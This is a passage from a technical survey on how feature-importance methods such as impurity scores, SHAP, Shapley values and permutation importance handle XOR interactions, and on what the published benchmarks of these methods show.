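An input can even score higher on a target that it predicts less well. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, give an example with two inputs and two possible targets, A and B. X1 provides more information about A than about B, both alone and when X2 is known:

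| Target | Information from X1 alone, in bits | Information from X1 once X2 is known | Input that the tree uses first | Importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.091 | 0.269 | X1 | 0.091 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.243 | X2 | 0.243 |

X1 scores higher for B only because the tree for B splits on it second. Shapley values average the two information columns, which gives X1 about 0.18 bits for A and 0.12 for B and so puts the targets in the expected order.

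### Do the scores converge to one half?

Ayad and colleagues state that a tree's Gini scores on XOR should converge to 0.5 for each input as the dataset grows. They assume, for simplicity, that the tree splits on both inputs at each level, and conclude that both should reduce impurity equally.

A single decision tree doesn't divide the credit equally between two fair bits, because its top node can split on only one of them. More data makes the scores more unequal, because the first split reduces impurity only by chance, and that reduction shrinks towards 0. The scores from any one tree therefore approach 0 for the input split first and 1 for the other. Each input's score averages one half over many independent datasets, since each goes first about half the time.

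In Ayad and colleagues' experiment, with 1,000 rows and uncorrelated inputs, a single tree scored the inputs 0.44 and 0.56. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored them 0.69 and 0.31. The inputs were normally distributed, with means of 0 and 1, rather than fair bits. If the XOR rule depends on whether each input is above zero, the input with mean 1 is positive in about 84% of rows. As with the biased coin, the other input is then informative by itself. A tree that splits first on the input with mean 0 would score the two at about 0.47 and 0.53, close to the reported result.

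When Ayad and colleagues flipped half the labels, which makes Y unrelated to the inputs, a tree still gave the two inputs importance scores of 0.83 and 0.17. Because these scores always sum to 1, they cannot show that neither input is informative.

Inputs with many possible values also change the scores in another way. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that on such XOR data, a greedy algorithm makes its first cut at random, because no cut helps, and then cuts the other input at 1/2, where the class changes. A two-level greedy tree therefore makes mistakes unless its first cut happens to fall at 1/2, while a tree forced to start with a cut at 1/2 makes none.

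The position of the random first cut also affects the credit. Suppose both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first cut is at X1 = 1/4. Above that cut, the tree splits on X2 and then on X1 again, at 1/2, and this later cut gives X1 two thirds of the total credit. If the first cut were at 1/3, the inputs would get half each, and if it were at 1/2, X1 would get nothing. Roughly equal scores from one tree can therefore also be an accident of where the first cut fell.

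### Averaging over random trees

Each tree uses one order of inputs, so averaging over trees with different orders can restore equal credit. A random forest varies its trees by fitting each one to a random resample of the rows and limiting the choice at each node to K random inputs. With K = 1, the trees are "totally randomised", meaning that the choice of input at each split doesn't depend on Y.

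On plain XOR, half of these trees start with X1 and half with X2. With impurity measured as entropy in bits, each input's importance therefore averages 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. Sutera and colleagues prove that the match is general. Louppe and colleagues had worked out in 2013 what importance scores totally randomised trees would give with unlimited data. The formula adds up an input's gains over every set B of other inputs that the tree might already have used. With p inputs in total and k of them in B, the weight on each gain is:

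1/(number of sets of size k) × 1/(p − k) = k! × (p − k − 1)!/p!

The left side is the probability that a random path through the tree splits on exactly the inputs in B and then on the input being scored. The right side is the Shapley weight for B, so following a path down a random tree is equivalent to adding inputs in a random order. The value function is the mutual information between the inputs and Y. With Gini impurity, the same argument gives each XOR input 0.25 out of a total of 0.5.

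The theorem requires inputs with a limited number of values, a separate branch for each value, fully grown trees, and unlimited trees and data. It also fails when K is above 1, because the algorithm then compares inputs before choosing each split. Sutera and colleagues show that the scores still sum to the total information and that irrelevant inputs still score 0, but inputs with equal gains may score differently. They add that a strongly relevant input scores above 0 for any K. On XOR, this holds only if the algorithm breaks ties at random. If it always put X1 first, X1 would score 0 despite being strongly relevant.

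Scornet also recommends averaging over many shallow trees when inputs interact, but this may not fully equalise the scores in a forest that compares both XOR inputs at every node. The resamples all come from the same original rows, so more than half the trees will tend to split first on the input that has the stronger chance link to Y in those rows.

Totally randomised trees waste splits on irrelevant inputs, so they are not an easy replacement for greedy ones. Sutera and colleagues therefore think that values of K above 1 may still be worthwhile with limited data, since competition between inputs leads the trees to split on those with the most effect. With an XOR pair, however, competition can lead the trees to split on other inputs instead.

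### When a forest misses the pair

With only X1 and X2 in the data, a greedy tree that keeps splitting will find the rule, because either input is a good place to start. Adding irrelevant inputs makes this much harder. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this a "chicken and egg problem", because X1 and X2 each look as useless as an irrelevant input until the tree has split on the other.

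Suppose the data contain 10,000 rows and 1,000 fair bits, of which only two, X1 and X2, matter. Each split roughly halves the rows, so a path through the tree runs out of data after about 13 splits. If the early choices are effectively random, only about 2.6% of paths use X1 or X2.

Tan and colleagues prove that for XOR hidden among d independent fair bits, a greedy tree's error stays above a fixed level unless the number of rows grows exponentially with d. This holds even without noise in Y, and for random forests too. Finding the tree that best fits the data would identify the pair with a number of rows proportional only to the logarithm of d, but that search takes too much computation.

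The proof covers many functions besides XOR. With bits coded as −1 and +1, greedy trees fail whenever the terms of the function can't be arranged so that each adds at most one new input. XOR is the single term x1 × x2, which adds two. Greedy trees can generally learn x1 + x2 + x1 × x2 × x3, because they can find x1 and x2 separately, and then x3 is the only new input in the last term.

If other inputs have visible effects of their own, a tree will usually split on one of them instead of on an XOR input. In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) study "pure" interactions, in which neither input has any effect alone. They prove that until a branch has split on one input of such a pair, splitting on either leaves the expected output unchanged.

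Their simulations included this model, with six independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

Y = 10 × (X1 − 0.5) × (X2 − 0.5) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 + noise

The product is a smooth relative of XOR. It is positive when X1 and X2 are on the same side of 0.5 and negative when they are on opposite sides. Blum and colleagues compared ordinary random forests with three alternatives:

- **Extremely Randomized Trees** choose the positions of their cuts at random and keep the best of the cuts they try.
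- **Interaction Forests** can split a node on two inputs at once. One available split puts the cases where both inputs are high or both are low on one side, and all other cases on the other. On XOR, that single split would remove all the impurity.
- **Random Split Random Forests** make one random split followed by greedy ones, try several such combinations, and keep the one with the largest total decrease. On XOR, a combination that uses both inputs achieves the full decrease whichever comes first.

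The table shows their average squared errors with 500 rows and tuned settings. For comparison, a model that learned everything except the pair would have an error of about 0.69, and one that always predicted the average would have about 1.03.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Interaction Forests | 0.151 |
| Random Split Random Forests | 0.195 |
| Extremely Randomized Trees | 0.429 |
| Random forests | 0.518 |

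The ordinary forest detected part of the interaction, since its error was below 0.69. But even with a million rows, its error was higher than that of Interaction Forests or Random Split Random Forests with only 5,000. Lowering K did not help in this model either, and comparing all the inputs at every node seemed to work best.

The alternatives also have limits. In another model, the pair was weaker and a third input had a large effect. A method that ignored the pair but learned the rest perfectly would have had an error of about 0.17. With four inputs in the data, Interaction Forests and Extremely Randomized Trees both had errors of about 0.13, compared with 0.19 for ordinary forests. With 30 inputs, every method had an error above 0.20, which is worse than the 0.17 from ignoring the pair.

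A newer approach trains a neural network to design the whole tree. In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) pre-trained such a network on artificial datasets and tested it on parity. They limited each tree to five levels and added distractors, which were noisy copies of the correct answer. Without distractors, greedy trees handled five-bit parity well, as expected when every available split is on a relevant bit. But most methods got much worse when splitting on a distractor left too few levels for the parity bits. Trees that started from the network's design and were then trained further deteriorated more slowly. Wang and Johansson attribute this to the better starting point, and do not claim to have solved parity outright.

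If a forest splits on neither X1 nor X2, both have an impurity importance of 0. SHAP values and permutation importance can't recover their interaction either, because the model never learned it.

### An error, or an accurate record of the tree?

When a tree does learn XOR, the scores of 0 and 1 accurately describe how the algorithm built it. Splitting on X1 removed no impurity, and splitting on X2 then removed all of it. The scores may therefore be useful to someone studying the algorithm.

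However, the scores depend on the order of the splits, not just on the finished tree's outputs. A tree that splits on X1 first and one that splits on X2 first give the same output in all four cases, but their importance scores are swapped. SHAP depends only on the outputs, so it gives the two inputs equal credit in both trees.

The scores are no better as a description of the data. Fryer and colleagues call the XGBoost result "intuitively misleading", partly because they consider the inputs equally important. Scornet's analysis provides an objection that doesn't depend on equal credit. If inputs are independent and their effects add up, every tree's scores approach the variance that each input contributes as the data grow. When inputs interact, different trees can give different scores even with unlimited data, so Scornet calls impurity importance "ill-defined". A score of 0 for X1 is therefore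 not an estimate of any fixed property of X1.

Asymmetric Shapley values also allow shares of 0 and 1, but the case for those shares relied on a meaningful order, such as which measurement came first. The order in a greedy XOR tree comes from a chance imbalance in the sample, so the same case can't be made for the tree's shares.

Misreading the scores is most harmful when someone uses them to decide which inputs to delete. In Fryer and colleagues' data, deleting the input with a gain of 0 and retraining would reduce the classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 50%.

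## How existing methods score on exclusive-or data

Researchers have tested importance scores on XOR in two ways. Some compare the scores with a required answer, such as equal scores for the two inputs or exactly 1/2 each. Others add irrelevant inputs, called decoys, and check only whether a method finds the XOR inputs.

### Testing for equal scores

Fryer and colleagues calculated seven scores on 10,000 rows of XOR data and checked whether each one gave X1 and X2 the same value. Only XGBoost's gain failed, because it gave all the credit to one input. The table shows the other six.

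| Score | Each input | Share of the two inputs' total |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of an XGBoost model | 3.19 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, distance correlation | 0.265 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, affine-invariant distance correlation | 0.265 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, HSIC | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| XGBoost model trained on one input | 0 | undefined |
| Dependence on one input | 0 | undefined |

The first four scores range from 0.16 to 3.19, but they differ only in their units. When each method's scores are rescaled to sum to 1, all four methods give each input one half.

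The zeros in the last two rows are also equal, so they pass a test of equality. Single-input scores miss the target's dependence on the inputs, though Fryer and colleagues criticize them for failing to capture the symmetry between the features. They address dependence in a separate requirement that a set of inputs may have a value of zero only if the target is independent of it. By efficiency, at least one input then gets a nonzero Shapley value whenever the inputs jointly affect the target. Requiring both equality and a nonzero total rules out zero credit and unequal shares, but still allows full credit for each input.

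### Testing for exactly one half

Pries and colleagues set a much stricter test. They started with 196 basic methods and combined some of them with several machine-learning models, which gave 468 methods in total. Their XOR dataset had 1,000 rows, 250 for each of the four cases, and a second dataset added an irrelevant third input. To pass, a method had to score each XOR input within 0.01 of 1/2 in both datasets, and the irrelevant input within 0.01 of zero. Every method ran with its default settings and a time limit of one hour per dataset.

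Only 13 methods passed, 421 failed, and 34 gave no result because they were too slow or produced an error. Pries and colleagues name only two of the 13, the Berkelmans-Pries method itself and a random-forest score.

It is a little surprising that the forest passed. The rows are balanced, so a forest should give each input one half on average. But if each tree gives all its credit to the input it splits on second, the scores from 100 trees will typically differ from one half by about 0.05, which is five times the tolerance. The forest that passed must have had many more trees, been scored differently, or landed close to one half by chance.

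Three methods gave each XOR input a score of zero in both datasets. Pries and colleagues list them as "mutualInformation", "roughsetConsistency" and "fechner corr". All three had passed the tests on the random-switch data, where each input is informative by itself. Mutual information can detect XOR when applied to the two inputs together, so its zeros come from scoring the inputs one at a time.

AdaBoost, which builds a classifier from many weak ones, gave scores that summed to zero on three of the four XOR datasets in the wider study. By default, the weak classifiers are trees with a single split, and no weighted sum of such trees can represent XOR.

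On plain XOR, 353 methods gave X1 a wrong score and five gave it no usable one, so more than 60 of the 421 failures must have come from other errors. One such error was giving the irrelevant input a nonzero score, which 90 methods did in the second dataset.

One likely reason is that some scores give useless inputs a value of 1/2. One such score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen row with Y = 1 has a higher value of the input than a randomly chosen row with Y = 0, counting ties as half. It is 1/2 both for an XOR bit and for an unrelated coin flip. Such a score would give the required answer on plain XOR without detecting anything, and only the second dataset would reveal this. Pries and colleagues report that a classifier called lssvmRadial behaves this way, giving every input 0.5 on data where no input is informative.

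### What a pass or a failure means

The required answer assumes that the inputs should share a total of 1 equally. A method that gives each input full credit, or gives credit only to the pair, therefore fails even if it measures exactly what its authors intended. Failure is also weak evidence against a method that uses other units. The table shows what several scores should return on the second dataset, given a perfect model and no sampling noise.

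| Score | Each XOR input | Irrelevant input | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, mutual information in bits | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Shapley value, mutual information with natural logarithms | 0.347 | 0 | no |
| Shapley value, reduction in squared error | 0.125 | 0 | no |
| Average absolute SHAP value of the output | 0.25 | 0 | no |
| Loss of accuracy after refitting without the input | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
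| Loss of accuracy after shuffling the input | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Share of variance lost after refitting | 1 | 0 | no |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

The first two rows show the same score computed with different logarithm bases, and the base alone determines whether it passes. The distance-correlation score of 0.265 that Fryer and colleagues reported would also fail, although it divides its total equally between the two inputs.

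The accuracy scores match the required 0.5 only by coincidence. A guess between two equally likely outputs is right half the time, so 0.5 is the entire improvement over guessing, and these scores credit all of it to each bit. With three-bit parity, an equal share of the total is 1/3, but shuffling any one bit still lowers accuracy by 0.5.

Even then, shuffling often misses the target by chance. A shuffled bit keeps its original value in about half of the 1,000 rows, but the exact number varies, so the loss of accuracy after one shuffle is within 0.01 of 0.5 only about half the time. To pass, a method must be that close for both inputs in both datasets, which would happen about 7% of the time with a single shuffle. Averaging over five shuffles raises the pass rate to about 50%. Pries and colleagues ran each method only once, and they acknowledge that averaging repeated runs of the random methods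 would give a better picture.

The XOR test is one of 18 tests, each based on a property that Pries and colleagues had proved for their own method. Their method passed all 18, as they say they expected, and the next best passed 11. So the ranking mostly measures how closely other methods resemble theirs.

One of the 18 tests contradicts the elimination axiom in a rival theory by Catav and colleagues. The axiom requires that adding inputs to the data never lowers the score of an existing input, but the test fails any method with this property. The largest-gain score must satisfy the axiom, so it cannot pass the test.

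A method can also rank highly without being useful. One of the top 20, with 10 passes, is listed as "null", the name the R package caret gives to a model that ignores its inputs. "roughsetConsistency" tied for second place with 11 passes despite giving both XOR inputs zero importance. Pries and colleagues warn that the tests vary in difficulty and that some will matter more to one user than another.

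The study is still a useful survey of the scores people get from available software. Someone who reads a default score as a share of the total will usually be wrong on XOR, whichever division of credit is right. In a separate test on XOR and other datasets with interchangeable inputs, methods only had to give those inputs equal scores, and 45 passed while 421 failed. The choice of units can't explain those failures, though random variation between runs may explain some.

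### Finding two inputs among decoys

In *How good neural networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a method can rank the two XOR inputs above the decoys. Their inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class depended on whether the first two were on the same side of 0.5. They kept the number of rows at 1,000 and increased the number of inputs in steps from 2 to 2,048, all but two of them decoys. They graded each of the 20 methods on the percentage of relevant inputs in its top two places, averaged over the different numbers of inputs.

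In another dataset, called "ring", points near a circle belong to one class. Both coordinates matter, as in XOR, but each is also informative by itself.

| Method | XOR | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | 81.8% | 34.8% |
| Relief | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| CancelOut (sigmoid version) | 67.4% | 21.2% |
| Random-forest impurity score | 54.5% | 100% |
| Shuffling inputs of a neural network | 53.0% | 25.8% |
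| Shapley values of a neural network | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| TreeSHAP | 40.2% | 100% |
| mRMR | 12.5% | 100% |

A random ranking would average about 18% over all 11 sizes. With only two inputs, any ranking scores 100%, and with four, a random ranking scores 50% on average. mRMR, which selects inputs that are informative alone and don't repeat each other, did no better than chance on XOR, though it found both inputs every time on the ring.

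LassoNet is a neural network trained with a penalty that makes it drop inputs. Its score of 81.8% matches 9/11, the average it would get by finding both inputs at every size up to 512 and neither at 1,024 or 2,048. Relief, a 1992 algorithm tested on parity from the start, came second. It compares each row with its nearest neighbours in the same class and in the other class. This can reveal an XOR pair because Relief uses all the inputs to find the neighbours, but with enough decoys the neighbours become almost arbitrary.

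How a method divides the credit made very little difference to its score. Passemiers and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to neural networks of the same design, and all ten scored between 52.3% and 54.5% on XOR. Shuffling gives each XOR input full credit and the Shapley value gives each input half, yet both methods found the inputs about equally often. The scores depended on whether the network had learned the XOR rule. Most methods did much worse with 128 or more inputs.

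Random forests did worse on XOR than on the ring, which Passemiers and colleagues also blame on the greedy search for splits. Results reversed between the two datasets, so it is risky to choose a method from its XOR result alone. Passemiers and colleagues recommend keeping single-input scores because they expect inputs with some effect of their own to be more common in real data than in their artificial data. When they combined the ring, XOR and two roughly additive inputs in one dataset, methods tended to find the inputs that suited their model. Neural networks found the XOR inputs most easily, while forests and mRMR found the ring inputs. They conclude that inputs with additive effects will hide those that matter only in combination unless there are many more rows than inputs.

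### XOR in images

Poor scores in a decoy test may mean only that the model failed to learn. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, largely removed this problem by explaining models that classified XOR images with at least 99.9% accuracy. They used 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, each containing a T-shaped and an L-shaped block in fixed positions. Each shape either brightened or darkened the background, and an image's class depended on whether both shapes had the same effect.

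One measure was the share of all importance that falls on the shapes. The shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or slightly more after blurring, so a map that spread importance evenly over the whole image would score at least 12.5%.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods on two types of neural network and three backgrounds (random noise, smoothed noise and photographs). PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on XOR. Both are designed to recover the part of the input that carries the signal, which is easier when both shapes are always present in the same places. With smoothed backgrounds, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model at all. So a model can learn XOR perfectly and still get a poor explanation.

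Clark and colleagues blame suppressor variables, which have no association with the target by themselves but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the model can use a background pixel next to a shape to estimate how bright the background is underneath the shape. The researchers count any importance given to such a pixel as an error.

XOR makes that rule hard to justify from the data alone. A pixel inside the T is brightened in half the images of each class, so it has no association with the class by itself and helps only in combination. Like a suppressor, it gives no gain when added first but some gain when added last. Clark and colleagues can tell the two apart because their definition also accepts pixels linked to the class "by construction", and they constructed the images. A scientist with real data does not know which pixels are linked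 to the class in this way.

A map that highlights the background may correctly describe the network if the network uses those pixels to cancel noise.

### Finding the pair

The decoy and image tests score individual inputs, so a method that gives credit to the pair needs a different test. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) provides one. The target was half of x3 plus the XOR of x1 and x2, and five more inputs were irrelevant. The eight inputs form 28 pairs, and only one pair interacts. Oh trained a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network on 3,000 rows and explained 20 predictions from each, repeating everything with five random seeds.

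Averaged over the predictions, three methods ranked the right pair first for every model they could handle: k-SII (a Shapley interaction index), the interaction version of TreeSHAP (which works only on tree models), and Oh's own method, case-based feature importance. This task has three times as many rows as the one Passemiers and colleagues set and at most five decoys, so it is much easier. But the results show that the usual pair scores work on XOR once a model has learned it.

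Averaging also helped. Across Oh's seven scenarios with interactions, including XOR, k-SII found the right pairs in the trained models' individual predictions about 94% to 95% of the time, and Oh's method did so 86% to 91% of the time. Friedman's H-statistic, an older dataset-level measure, was less reliable, finding every pair for the random forest but only 54% for XGBoost and 15% for the neural network.

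Oh's method also suits XOR because, for each input in a prediction, it compares the input's effect on its own with its effect when all the other inputs keep their actual values. In two-bit XOR, the first effect is 0 and the second is 1/2 or −1/2, so the method would label each bit "amplified", meaning that the other inputs strengthen its effect. Each bit gets full credit, since the output moves by only 1/2 in total, but the label shows that this credit depends on the other bit.

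The same comparison can be used to search for pairs with less computation. Oh first ranks inputs by how strongly each interacts with all the others combined, then scores pairs only among the top 12. In data with five interacting pairs and up to 200 inputs, the first step always kept all ten relevant inputs. Unlike a screen based on single-input scores, this step keeps an XOR pair if the model has learned the interaction.

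### What the two kinds of test can establish

If a score has a known formula, its value on XOR can be calculated from the four rows of the table without an experiment. A Shapley value gives 1/2, and a removal score gives 1. Running the software is useful for checking whether the program does what its description says, whether the model learned the rule, and how much the result varies by chance. An exact-value test can find such problems only if it compares a method's result with the value implied by that method's definition. For example, shuffling an input should raise the squared error by 0.5, so an increase of 0.3 would indicate a problem whether or not half credit is right.

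Decoy tests don't need to specify how much credit each input should get. They can show that a method is unsuitable for finding inputs that matter only together, which is a practical reason not to use a method that gives both XOR inputs zero credit for that purpose. But (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0.3, 0.7) all put the two XOR inputs above the decoys, so the test can't distinguish between them. The image test is even more permissive, because a map that put all its importance on the T and none on the L would get full marks for the share of importance on the shapes, despite ignoring half of the XOR rule.

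Even the decoy test depends on a particular definition of importance. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several senses of irrelevance, and an XOR bit is irrelevant in only some of them.

| An input is irrelevant if ... | XOR bit | Unrelated coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| it is independent of the target by itself | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| it adds no information once the other inputs are known | relevant | irrelevant |
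| the best possible model does as well without it | relevant | irrelevant |
| the best linear model does as well without it | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| setting it at random to different values leaves the target's distribution unchanged | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| the function never depends on it | relevant | irrelevant |

The third and fourth rows differ because a linear model cannot represent XOR. Raskutti and colleagues conclude from such differences that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same sense of irrelevance. By that standard, a single ranking of 468 methods is not meaningful, because it compares correlations, removal scores and Shapley values with one answer. A decoy test that includes single-input scores also breaks the rule, since those scores correctly rate an XOR bit like a coin flip.

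A biologist looking for genes that matter only in combination has a definite task, which determines the sense of importance that counts. The biologist can therefore reasonably compare every available method on XOR with decoys, whatever each was designed to measure, but would learn little from whether a method gives each gene a score of 0.5. The numbers of rows and decoys matter more, because results from 1,000 rows and 2,046 decoys may not carry over to a study with 100 patients and 20,000 genes.
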